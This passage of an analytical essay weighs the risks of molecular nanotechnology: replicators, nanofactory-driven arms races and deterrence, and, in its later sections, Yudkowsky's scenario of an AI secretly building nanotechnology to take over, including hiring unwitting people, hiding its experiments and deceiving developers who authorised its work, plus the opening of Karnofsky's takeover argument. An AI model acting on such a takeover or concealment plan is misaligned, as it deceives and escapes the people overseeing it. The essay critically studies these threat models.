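Without MNT, grey goo in Drexler's sense cannot exist, because nobody could make its diamondoid parts. The wider danger of something that copies itself and spreads beyond control would remain. Mirror bacteria, for example, would be made with biochemistry and would not need mechanosynthesis. Ordinary bacteria also show that a cell of this general kind can live and divide, whereas nobody has shown that a free-living diamondoid replicator could do either.

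Grey goo, if it worked as Drexler feared, could strip the carbon from nearly everything alive within weeks or months. Mirror bacteria would probably spread more slowly, over years, and some species might resist them or evolve defences. People who depended on vulnerable crops could still lose their food supply.

Nanofactories alone would not cause grey goo, because somebody would still have to design and release a separate self-replicating machine, which would probably be harder to make than the factory. Nanofactories might even help against mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures to fail because nobody can deploy them everywhere. Freitas designed his defensive robots to be deployed that widely, though nobody knows whether such robots are possible.

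A deliberate release is harder to rule out than an accidental one for either kind of replicator. Neither would spare the people who released it, so it would appeal mainly to a group that wanted to kill indiscriminately. A government with nanofactories would have more use for weapons it could aim.

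## Cheap nanofactories in a world of rival states

Several governments might acquire working nanofactories before anyone builds AI that thinks better than people do. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder thought this would put the world in grave danger even if nobody released a replicator or wanted to destroy the biosphere. In their chapter on nanotechnology in the 2008 collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, they placed two risks well above all the others they examined: a global war fought with nano-built weapons, and domination by governments that have nanofactories. They thought the probability of one or the other before 2100 was high.

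### What would become cheap

If nanofactories can copy themselves cheaply, a product's price is mostly the cost of design, raw material and energy. Phoenix and Treder expected raw material to cost a few dollars a kilogram. They used Phoenix's estimate that production would take 200 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram. They compared this to refining aluminium, but it is more than ten times what a smelter uses. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add $20 to the price of each kilogram.

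That is very little for a computer chip, a drug or a jet engine. But the electricity would cost $30,000 for a 1,500-kilogram car and about $50 for a house brick. Stronger materials would make the car lighter, and factories that built their own solar panels might make electricity cheaper. Still, on Phoenix's figure, the first nanofactories would mostly make light, expensive goods, and much of heavy industry would be unaffected.

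Weapons, sensors and medical devices are light and expensive. A nanofactory could produce a new design within hours, and a prototype would cost no more than a later copy. Medical researchers and weapons designers could therefore test ideas much faster. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would be new kinds of drone and centrifuges for enriching uranium. A nanofactory rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another, so a state would still need roughly five tonnes of natural uranium for a simple bomb. Inspectors could monitor the uranium even if they lost track of the centrifuges.

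Cheap sensors would help governments watch almost everyone. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) describes a scenario in which a government makes millions of tiny hidden devices to spy on foreigners and later uses them on its own citizens. The same devices could expose terrorists, or let citizens record abuses by the police. Umbrello and Baum could not decide whether the overall effect would be good or bad, partly because people disagree about how much privacy is worth.

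Nanofactories could also weaken trade. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* imagines a Japan that no longer depends on foreign food and raw materials, and a hostile Europe racing to catch up. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Treder warned that China could face violent turmoil if foreigners stopped buying its manufactured goods. He and Phoenix also argued that countries that trade with each other rarely fight, and that a victor who could rebuild cheaply would have less reason to avoid destruction.

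Trade helps keep the peace, but not very reliably. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Countries with nanofactories would probably still trade services, designs and scarce elements, although Phoenix and Treder expected quarrels over copied designs. Weaker trade would remove one restraint on war but would not give anyone a new reason to start one.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) suggested that states might come into conflict over territory. Cheap machinery would let them mine the deep ocean, Antarctica and space, where ownership is unsettled. He thought this was the issue most likely to cause serious hostility even between democracies.

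### From fast production to a first strike

Phoenix and Treder argue that nanofactories could lead to an unstable arms race. They reason that a state with nanofactories can enlarge its arsenal within days, so its rivals can't be sure how strong it is or will be next week. Each state fears that another will soon be able to disarm it, so any state that believes it is ahead is tempted to attack before it loses its lead. An agreement to limit weapons could remove this temptation, but nanofactories are so easy to hide that no state could trust the others to comply.

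Phoenix and Treder expected many states to join an arms race using nanofactories, and the balance between them to change quickly. The Cold War, by contrast, had two main rivals of roughly equal strength, and building nuclear weapons was slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect.

Suppose two states double their factories in the same time T, and one starts a time d before the other. The leader's advantage is then

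leader's factories / follower's factories = 2^(d/T)

If the number of factories doubles every hour, a state with a ten-hour head start has about a thousand times as many as its rival. Gubrud imagined doubling times as short as fifteen minutes and a complete military build-up in about a day.

This advantage lasts only while both states can keep doubling, and energy would soon stop them. On Phoenix's figure, a kilogram of factory that makes its own mass every hour uses 200 kilowatts. Starting from one kilogram, the factories would need all the electricity in the United States, about 500 gigawatts, after 21 doublings, in less than a day. They would then weigh about 2,500 tonnes and could make 2,500 tonnes of weapons an hour, but they could not speed up without more power. A rival with the same power supply that began ten hours later would be far behind on the first day. After a month, it would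 be 25,000 tonnes behind the leader's total of 1.8 million, or about 1.4 per cent.

The factories could build solar panels to get around this limit. A square metre of panel producing 50 watts on average would have to weigh less than 20 grams, a quarter as much as office paper, to generate in three days the energy used to make it. Phoenix and Treder suggested that factories and all their supporting equipment might double in a few days, but called this speculation. Raw material is a weaker limit, because the products would be mostly carbon and other common elements.

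Software might slow a build-up more than energy would. Phoenix and Treder point out that adding a motor to a computer design is much easier than controlling that motor in a real robot, and they expected programming to be most of the work of developing smart weapons. Fast production is therefore dangerous mainly if a state starts with tested designs. Even then, a lead of a few hours might matter for only a day or two.

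### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

Uncertainty about an enemy's strength can make a government either more cautious or more aggressive. Suppose a state cares mainly about its survival. Let f be the chance that its first strike fails and brings ruinous retaliation, and let q be the chance that its rival will destroy it if it waits. The state has reason to strike only if f is smaller than q. Later in the Cold War, submarines armed with nuclear missiles kept f close to 1 for both sides. Each side knew that the other had little to gain by attacking, so q was low.

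Gubrud describes several ways nanofactories might reduce f. Swarms of tiny sensors could find the submarines, and insect-sized machines could sabotage missiles before launch. Cheap interceptors could shoot down many of the remaining missiles, while deep shelters, perhaps dug within days, could protect the population. An attacker would need nearly all of this to work at once, because a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

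The other side could also respond. Gubrud thought that the larger nuclear powers could expand their arsenals to tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade with conventional technology. Early nanoscale machines would probably be very sensitive to radiation, so nuclear weapons would be effective against them. He doubted that any state would get far enough ahead to disarm a nuclear power, or that democratic politicians would risk the attempt.

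Gubrud was more worried about rivals of equal strength whose forces mingled at sea or in orbit. A laser beam crosses 100 kilometres in a third of a millisecond, but a warning takes more than 60 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. A state that fired everywhere at once could therefore destroy many enemy weapons before they received an order to fire back. This is a good argument for keeping such forces apart, and he called for a treaty against weapons in orbit. But the argument doesn't show that a surprise attack could also destroy the nuclear weapons on the enemy's own territory.

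Phoenix and Treder argued that if everybody expected the first state with a nanofactory to attack the others, a government that built one and was not attacked would know that it was first and have strong reason to strike immediately. This argument holds only if governments believe it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although some prominent people urged it to. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs at first and could not have multiplied them in a day. Phoenix and Treder warned that if their argument was wrong but leaders accepted it, it could cause needless and destructive attacks.

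### Hiding factories from inspectors and attackers

Verification is harder when a state has less to hide. Phoenix and Treder imagine a starter factory that is easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. A factory that makes a kilogram an hour would use about as much electricity as a large supermarket, so inspectors could easily miss it. A secret plant that made 100 tonnes of weapons a day would need more than 800 megawatts, the output of a large power station, and would have to get rid of the heat. Gubrud concluded that states could verify a promise not to build huge arsenals if they let each other monitor their territory, but he expected such agreements to collapse in a serious crisis.

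Inspections would therefore not prevent a sudden build-up, because a state could keep a few small factories and start doubling their number whenever it chose. Inspections might give other states a few days' warning, but they would offer less protection against terrorists, who need far fewer weapons. Phoenix and Treder thought that one briefcase of nano-built weapons might kill a large share of the people in a stadium.

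Hidden factories also make a first strike less attractive. If inspectors can't find a factory, an attacker may not find it either, and the defeated state could use it to start rebuilding its forces. The argument for striking first assumes that nanofactories are hard for inspectors to find but easy for an attacker to find and destroy. This is possible, for instance if the attacker has much better sensors, but Phoenix and Treder don't explain why it is likely.

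Nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier in such a war, and Phoenix and Treder list this among the biggest unanswered questions. They suggest an organisation that would develop defensive technology openly and give it to everyone. If defence were easy, several armed states could coexist even if some were unreliable. In 2008 they knew of no detailed study of nano-built weapons, so no engineering analysis supported either their pessimism or the more hopeful view.

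### Three attempts to weigh the effects

Three later assessments of how much this matters agree that nanofactories could be extremely important, but they use different methods and reach different conclusions.

| Assessment | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (2015) | Interviews with five people and a brief review of the literature | Weapons are a serious concern, but it is unclear whether faster progress would be good or bad |
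| Umbrello and Baum (2018) | A list of effects in each sector, weighed without numbers | The effects are probably good overall, mainly because of the environment |
| Snodin (2022) | About nine months of full-time work, with personal probabilities | The overall effect is unknown, and hastening the technology is probably a mistake |

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the subject deserved more of its attention. Its staff did not try to settle the technical dispute, and they acknowledged relying heavily on Drexler's perspective because so few other people had worked on the subject. Their conclusion about weapons follows from the premise that a nanofactory could make almost anything modern industry makes, including weapons and more nanofactories. The interviews don't provide separate evidence that such a machine is possible or that states would use it to start a war.

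Umbrello and Baum add up the effects on wealth, the environment, the military, surveillance, AI and space travel, plus a term for anything they missed. They don't quantify any of these effects, and they admit that their sum ignores how one might change another. They expect greater wealth to bring only modest benefits, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who are already rich. They think the environmental benefits could be much larger, since nanofactories could make cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

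This part of their case has weakened since 2018. They wrote that solar power could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world, but conventional factories have since made it one of the cheapest sources of new electricity. Nanofactories might still help remove carbon dioxide already in the air, but the world needs them less for solar panels than Umbrello and Baum supposed.

Umbrello and Baum are much more hopeful than Gubrud about military matters. They note that only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. They also think that cheap precision weapons might persuade states to give up nuclear ones. Gubrud predicted instead that nuclear arsenals might grow to hundreds of thousands or even millions of warheads. The small number of nuclear states is weak evidence for the hopeful view, because nuclear weapons are expensive and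 difficult to make, and nanofactories would remove much of the expense. Precision weapons might replace some nuclear ones, but a state that feared a disarming attack would have a strong reason to keep both.

Snodin guessed that there was only a 1–2 per cent chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 and before transformative AI, which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If nanotechnology did come first and within 20 years, he gave a 70 per cent chance of very dramatic effects.

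He thought it more likely that AI would come first. He put the chance of that route at about 3 per cent by multiplying three guesses: a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then produce it by 2040. Many forecasters would now give a higher figure for transformative AI. Raising it to 50 per cent and keeping the other guesses would give a result of 10 per cent. A higher chance of early AI therefore raises the chance of early nanotechnology, but lowers the chance that nanotechnology comes before AI, as this scenario requires.

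Snodin's numbers make his reasoning easier to check, but they are still guesses. The strongest evidence in the three assessments is about the present state of the research, such as how little funding it gets and how slowly it has progressed. Their conclusions about arms races, deterrence and the balance of good and harm rest only on argument and historical analogy.

### Which technology should come first?

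If nanofactories came first, they could make powerful computers cheaply and so hasten AI. Umbrello and Baum worry that once an AI could improve itself, faster computers might help it go more quickly from fairly weak to far more capable than people, leaving its developers less time to correct its behaviour. But cheap surveillance might help governments find reckless AI projects.

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, other things being equal, superintelligence should come before dangerous nanotechnology. A superintelligence could greatly reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not do the same for the risks from superintelligence. Humanity would therefore have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but only the danger from superintelligence if that came first. Superintelligence could also virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids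 and supervolcanoes, which is another reason not to delay it.

Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology on its own carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 10 per cent risk, and that a superintelligence would remove the whole risk from nanotechnology. Humanity's chance of surviving is then 90 per cent if superintelligence comes first, and 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, if nanotechnology does.

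But the risk from AI may change while people wait. Bostrom recognised that his argument assumes superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. If the extra years allowed researchers to cut its risk from 10 per cent to less than about 5 per cent, developing nanotechnology first would be safer. However, nanofactories could shorten the delay by making computers cheaper.

Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to guide it. Their objection is partly right. If nanofactories prevented a nuclear war, their arrival could lower the total risk, and the 5 per cent in the calculation would have the wrong sign. Nobody has shown whether nanofactories would raise or lower the total risk.

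A more basic problem is that AI might arrive first without managing the risks of nanotechnology. Gubrud preferred nanotechnology to come early, because the world would have more time to understand what self-copying factories meant. If AI came first, he expected it to speed up the development of nanofactories so much that nobody could control the result. Bostrom's argument concerns a superintelligence that is both able and willing to protect humanity, whereas Gubrud imagined rival armies using AI to design weapons. An AI that obeyed one government would probably help it win the arms race. Governments might then get nanofactories sooner, with the same institutions and rivalries as before.

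In practice, nobody is choosing whether AI or advanced nanotechnology comes first. Snodin estimated that only $10–100 million a year went into work aimed fairly directly at advanced nanotechnology, a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. Unless that changes, AI will probably come first, whether or not that is safer. Bostrom's argument may still be a reason not to hasten nanotechnology, but it is a poor reason to hasten AI, because nanofactories are not close enough that AI would need to be sped up to arrive before them.

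### The same dangers without nanofactories

Gubrud wrote in 1997 that advanced AI could lead to essentially the same dilemmas even if molecular assemblers proved unworkable. Human workers and soldiers limit what factories and armies can do, because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. If machines could replace them in every job, a government could order a huge military build-up without persuading anybody to take part. A fully automated industrial system could also build more factories, although Gubrud expected it to copy itself much more slowly than a nanofactory.

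Phoenix and Treder thought nanofactories would have less effect if they were delayed until 2040 or 2050, because other technologies would by then have many of the same strengths. They considered such a delay implausible and thought a large programme might succeed before 2020. Snodin's median date, if the technology is possible, was 2110. If he is even roughly right, Phoenix and Treder's reasoning implies that conventional technology will bring many of these changes first.

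Cheap robots, cameras and capable software would be enough to bring about robot soldiers, mass surveillance and the loss of most manufacturing jobs, even without nanofactories. Automated factories could also reduce trade by making more goods near their buyers, although countries would still import metals and fuel they lacked.

An arms race would be slower without nanofactories. If automated factories took a year to double in number, a month's head start would give a state about 6 per cent more of them than its rival, far too small a lead to disarm it. Satellites could detect the mines, steelworks and power stations, which would make verification easier but would also show an attacker what to bomb. The lack of nanofactories would affect small groups most, because a terrorist with one in a basement could make weapons that otherwise require an industrial supply chain, which states already have.

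## An AI that builds nanotechnology to take over

An AI might build the first nanofactory and keep it for itself. The best-known version of this scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person. It could do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, so human industry would be very slow by its standards. It would therefore look for "rapid infrastructure", his term for a way to change the physical world on a large scale at closer to its own speed. He thinks molecular nanotechnology would suit it well, because the basic operations are fast and atoms are precise parts in endless supply.

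In outline, the AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful machine parts. It has existing commercial services make the first parts and finds a person who doesn't know the customer is an AI to assemble them. The resulting crude machines build better ones, and within a few generations the AI no longer needs human factories. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week once the AI could solve the protein folding problem.

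*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, gives the scenario a grimmer ending. The finished machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky called them "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase he seems to have coined the year before. He has since mostly dropped "diamondoid", because it made people argue about whether anyone could build diamond atom by atom. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book presenting the wider argument about superhuman AI to general readers.

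The scenario has five premises: MNT is possible, the AI can design it largely by calculation, getting the design to work takes few slow experiments, the work goes unnoticed or at least unstopped, and the result gives the AI decisive power. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the whole scenario only about a 33 per cent chance.

People who disagree about the scenario don't always disagree about whether MNT is possible. In a 2023 online debate, one participant expected a million superintelligences by 2030, while the other, a computational physicist, thought that wildly optimistic. Both put the chance that some self-copying technology, made from any material, could outdo bacteria at about 95 per cent or more. The physicist gave a diamondoid version no more than a 10 per cent chance, and had no idea how far versions made from other materials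 could surpass bacteria. The two mainly disagreed about how much computing and laboratory work it would take to develop such technology.

### A plan that met a real surface

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s, shows how experimental results can differ from calculations. It planned to make diamond mechanically, assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a nanofactory. Freitas and Merkle expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

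Nearly all the work was theoretical. In one typical study, the group simulated a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms and presses them onto diamond. The carbon bonded to the surface readily, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and removing the carbon with it took less energy than leaving the carbon behind. In simulations of the movement, a tool with germanium atoms at the tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later paper's more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. The group also found that two loaded tools would fuse if they met, and that a tool could tear hydrogen from its neighbour.

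Moriarty, the sceptic from Nottingham, led the only experimental team that joined the project. He had earlier argued that even this simple reaction was close to impossible in practice. Starting in 2008, his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. They needed an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its probe, and the probe kept losing its sharp tip. On silicon, a researcher can repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and switched to silicon, where they used a probe to flip atoms between two positions.

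Moriarty said in 2023 that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Nobody had used a probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much harder than sliding one along. The physicist in the online debate, who had corresponded with Moriarty, guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory would take at least 60 more years at the current rate of research, if it ever came.

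CBN has since placed carbon with a tool that also relies on germanium, so part of this assessment is out of date and the earlier theorists had a good idea. But about twenty years passed before anyone successfully tested a related design, and the test required a new kind of microscope and a different surface. An AI with the same calculations in 2004 might have picked the right chemistry, but it would still have had to learn about blunt probes by using one or from somebody who had.

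### Why accurate simulation is expensive

Physicists have known the basic law governing chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, for a century, but it is hard to solve. Electrons repel one another, so a full solution has to describe all of them jointly, and its size grows exponentially with the number of electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points along each dimension of space, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing the ten electrons in a water molecule takes 10³⁰.

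Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing time that accurate methods need grows so quickly with the size of the molecule that they are practical only for small ones, while faster methods leave out effects that may matter.

| Method | Extra cost of ten times as many atoms | Practical size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled cluster, the usual standard of accuracy | about 10 million times | tens of atoms | too slow for most surfaces and machine parts |
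| Density functional theory (DFT) | about 1,000 times | hundreds to a few thousand atoms | errors of 0.1 electronvolts or more are common |
| Models that learn from DFT results | about 10 times | many thousands of atoms | unreliable on unfamiliar arrangements |
| Standard molecular dynamics | about 10 times | millions of atoms | bonds can't form or break |

Reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes a predicted rate by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.2 electronvolts changes it by a factor of about 2,300. The two bonds that compete for the carbon in CBN's experiments differ by only 0.06 electronvolts, so a typical DFT calculation might not reliably show which is stronger.

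Simulating movement takes even more computation. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. One operation of Drexler's arm takes a microsecond, or a billion steps. If each step took a minute with DFT, simulating the operation would take 1,900 years. Researchers can avoid most of this computation by simulating only the moment of contact, but they have to assume that nothing surprising happens before or after it.

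Machine learning had changed this a good deal by 2026. In 2025 Meta and its academic partners released more than 100 million DFT calculations, covering systems of up to 350 atoms. A model trained on such data can predict the forces on atoms roughly 10,000 times faster than DFT, which would cut the 1,900 years to about ten weeks. In the same year Microsoft researchers trained a neural network on more accurate calculations to learn the part of DFT that chemists usually approximate, which reduced errors in the energies of small molecules to about 0.04 electronvolts.

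These models make it practical to screen far more tools and simulate them for longer. But a model trained on DFT also reproduces DFT's errors, and its training examples are mostly ordinary molecules and solids, which don't resemble a bond stretched almost to breaking between two surfaces in a vacuum.

AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, is an imperfect precedent. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and MIRI's edition of *AGI ruin* notes that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. That is a fair point, but AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that people had measured in laboratories over half a century. The published record for mechanosynthesis is a few hundred trials with a handful of tools. Yudkowsky's other favourite precedent is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of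 Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of Go are exact and take very little computation to simulate, but an AI can't practise chemistry so easily.

A large quantum computer might remove much of the difficulty, because it could represent the joint behaviour of electrons directly, but nobody has yet built one big enough.

### Designing around ignorance

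A superintelligence could search for the few designs whose behaviour it could predict, so it wouldn't have to predict every reaction. Drexler's exploratory engineering takes the same approach, with wide margins for error. If the AI's energy calculations might be wrong by 0.2 electronvolts, it could choose reactions where the intended outcome is favoured by far more than that. It could also make the moving parts big, stiff and slow, so that simulations needing little computing power would describe them well enough.

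This is the best reply to the argument from simulation, and it probably works for gears and bearings. It works less well at the tip of the tool, where bonds have to break and form and there may be too few reliable reactions to build a factory. A margin also protects only against the kinds of error the designer anticipated, and Moriarty's blunt probe didn't come from a mistake in an energy calculation.

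The other reply is that a smarter mind would learn more from each experiment. MIRI's edition notes that each bit of new information can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty yes-or-no results could therefore in principle single out one theory from about a million. Human scientists get nowhere near this theoretical limit. They run confirmatory tests, overlook clues in their data, and often don't publish their failures.

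However, the limit applies to experiments whose outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the AI is already 93 per cent sure that a tool will work, one more success-or-failure trial gives it only about a third of a bit on average. A microscope image contains far more information than a yes or no, but it helps only if the competing theories predict different images. It would be hard to rule out that an AI might need a hundred times fewer experiments than people do, but the claim that it would need almost none requires a separate argument.

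Someone running a company that is trying to develop MNT argued that intelligence can't replace experiments. If he holds some fingers behind his back, he said, ten thousand geniuses with a billion years to think still can't work out how many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Schrödinger equation determines what a tool will do, while no known law determines the number of fingers. With unlimited computing power, an AI could replace most of the experiments with calculation. But an escaped AI would have limited computing power, so it would have to test which of its approximations were good. The company's head expected the laboratory work to take years whether a person or a machine did the thinking.

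Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that MNT would arrive by 2010, which is a reason for caution about how quickly it could be developed. In the discussion of *For FAI* (leplen 2013), a post on the forum LessWrong (FAI stands for "friendly AI"), a reader who had tried to make a career in the field thought that Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build MNT went well beyond Drexler's. The reader asked whether Drexler had ever implied that the change from crude machines to advanced ones would work without a lot of trial and error. Drexler's list of the generations of materials and devices still to come suggests that he expects a lot of it.

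### Keeping the work secret

Experiments also make the AI easier to catch. If it hires people to run them, it has to wait for deliveries, sample preparation and repairs, and its employees may start to wonder who they are working for. If it wants a laboratory without people, somebody has to build it first. Very few laboratories do mechanosynthesis, so a sudden series of orders for the equipment might attract attention. The early protein stages would be less conspicuous, because many companies already design and buy new proteins.

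One response is to assume that the AI has more help. The debater who expected a million superintelligences imagined them commanding an obedient nation, and thought they could build automated laboratories in a year or two. They might well make rapid progress, but an AI that commands a nation already has a great deal of power, and nanotechnology would only finish a takeover begun by other means. The 2008 scenario is alarming because the AI starts with little more than an internet connection.

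A more worrying possibility is that the AI could work openly. In MIRI's edition, the first example of a system that would have to be safe on the first try is one that people have explicitly authorised to build nanotechnology. A company might ask its AI to develop molecular machines for medicine and give it laboratories, staff and money. The AI would then have to hide only what it intended to do with the results. This would require no mysterious customer and could still work if the experiments took several years. But the developers would have to trust an AI that was deceiving them, and they would have those years to discover the deception.

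### Would the machines be decisive?

Freitas's limits on grey goo offer little protection here, because a weapon doesn't have to consume the biosphere. Eight tonnes of machines would be a milligram for each person on Earth. One of Freitas's smallest replicators would reach that mass after 72 doublings, which would take a day if the machines copied themselves only as quickly as fast-growing bacteria. On his assumption about waste heat, making eight tonnes would release about as much energy as a large power station produces in a quarter of an hour, too little for satellites to detect.

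But the machines would have to feed themselves outdoors, which nobody has designed a replicator to do, and then work inside a living body, which is a very different environment. They would also need about a month to spread around the world on the wind. Desktop factories kept indoors would avoid most of these problems, but people could find them and cut off their supplies.

Killing everyone would also be self-defeating for an AI that still depended on people to run its power stations and make its computer chips. Yudkowsky has made this point to explain why a pandemic can't simply replace nanotechnology in his argument. His AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to get rid of the people who keep its computers running. He has suggested that it might repurpose algae, which are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves. In this scenario, nanotechnology therefore has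 to serve as a weapon and also replace human industry. Replacing industry is much harder to do quickly, since a machine that can hide in a bloodstream is no use for making computer chips unless it can also work as part of a factory.

### A year or two, or much longer

Expert opinion varies widely on how much AI would speed up MNT. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full MNT around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI in 2029. AI has since advanced far more than Drexler's programme, so people who share Kurzweil's outlook now tend to expect AI to develop the nanotechnology. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably need no more than a year or two to develop technologies like MNT or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

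Richard Jones doubts that a superhuman AI could quickly develop molecular nanotechnology. On his blog, Soft Machines, he grants that it might plausibly do so if politics alone had held the field back. But if Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, it isn't clear that AI would help, since more intelligence doesn't make a bad design work.

Jones's objection is strong against diamondoid nanofactories and weaker against the takeover scenario as a whole. If Drexler's stiff machines proved unworkable, a superintelligence could build soft ones instead, as Jones himself recommends. The result might be closer to an engineered microbe, which would need water and nutrients, make frequent errors and have to repair itself constantly. It could still be very dangerous, but it would be less obviously capable of making a computer chip or doing without human industry within weeks.

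Cotra's forecast depends on much more than fast AI progress. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, uses it as an example of an argument with two parts. The first is that AI would become vastly more capable soon after it automated AI research, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything within a few years. Epoch points out that a nuclear weapon is harder to develop than an axe, no matter who is trying, and that hardly anyone has studied how hard MNT would be for a given population of AIs.

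Its proposal has three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need.

For MNT, the definition would have to make clear whether a crude device that places a few atoms counts, or only a factory that can make another factory. The time estimate would probably depend mainly on how many rounds of experiments must happen in sequence, because a large workforce can run many tests at once but can't use a result before it exists. If the AI needs no time to think between rounds, multiplying the number of rounds by the length of each gives the range.

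| Successive rounds of experiment | One month per round | One week per round | One day per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 years | 2 years | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 83 years | 19 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 830 years | 190 years | 27 years |

Cotra's year or two is about enough time for 100 weekly rounds or 500 daily ones. Yudkowsky's week is enough for one weekly round or seven daily ones. Nobody knows which row is realistic. Drexler's route has several generations of machines, and each has to work before it can build the next, so fewer than ten rounds in total seems very implausible. A hundred seems possible for an AI that learns efficiently, and so does several thousand.

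Epoch expects the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, but argues that modeling one is unnecessary. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build MNT in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. A failure by expert-level AIs wouldn't prove that a superintelligence would fail, but it would at least show what extra ability the superintelligence would need. People could then argue about that ability instead of about intelligence in general.

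Epoch also defends the method by citing past successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could take rockets into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch admits that it picked these examples because they came true. Both also relied on physics that could be worked out with pencil and paper, whereas much of the uncertainty about MNT is in chemistry that computers still model poorly. An estimate for MNT would therefore have a wide range, but even 3 to 30 years would be better supported than any estimate now available.

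### Is nanotechnology only an illustration?

Yudkowsky's defenders often say that the details don't matter. He calls nanotechnology his usual concrete example, and in 2008 he wrote that an AI that found one path blocked would choose another. Leplen, a materials scientist, complained in 2013 that the example did his cause more harm than good. An AI takeover using MNT can't be more probable than a takeover by any means, so the extra detail only gives a sceptical physicist a reason to stop reading. Several readers replied that MNT was one of many technologies an AI might invent, and that with so many options at least one would probably work.

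This is a sound defence of the general claim that AI could take over, because refuting diamondoid bacteria doesn't refute every other route. But each route needs its own evidence, and there is none for an unspecified "other technology". Having many routes also helps the argument less than it seems to, because they may not be independent. Ten independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each would give the AI a 65 per cent chance that at least one worked. If all ten depended on the same doubtful ability, such as inventing a new technology with almost no experiments, the chance might stay close to 10 per cent.

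The defence is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's other description of nanotechnology, as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. A lower bound has to be more secure than an illustration, and this one depends on an AI getting from purchased proteins to self-sufficient machines with very little trial and error. *Nanosystems* argues that advanced machines would work once built, but doesn't address how quickly an AI could build the first ones.

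Unlike most substitutes, nanotechnology also lets the AI in the story go from an internet connection to complete independence in days, before anyone has time to respond. Without it, an AI that wanted to replace humanity would need power stations, mines and chip factories for years, along with the people or robots to run them. It would have to keep humans cooperative, or at least alive, for much longer.

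## An AI takeover that uses no nanotechnology

Without nanotechnology, an AI trying to take over would have to rely on conventional computers, ordinary machines and people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks these would be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if they worked together. He mentions nanotechnology only in a footnote about another writer's version of the argument.

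### Several hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky starts with an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Creating such a system by training takes far more computing than running it does. Using figures adapted from a report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

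10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

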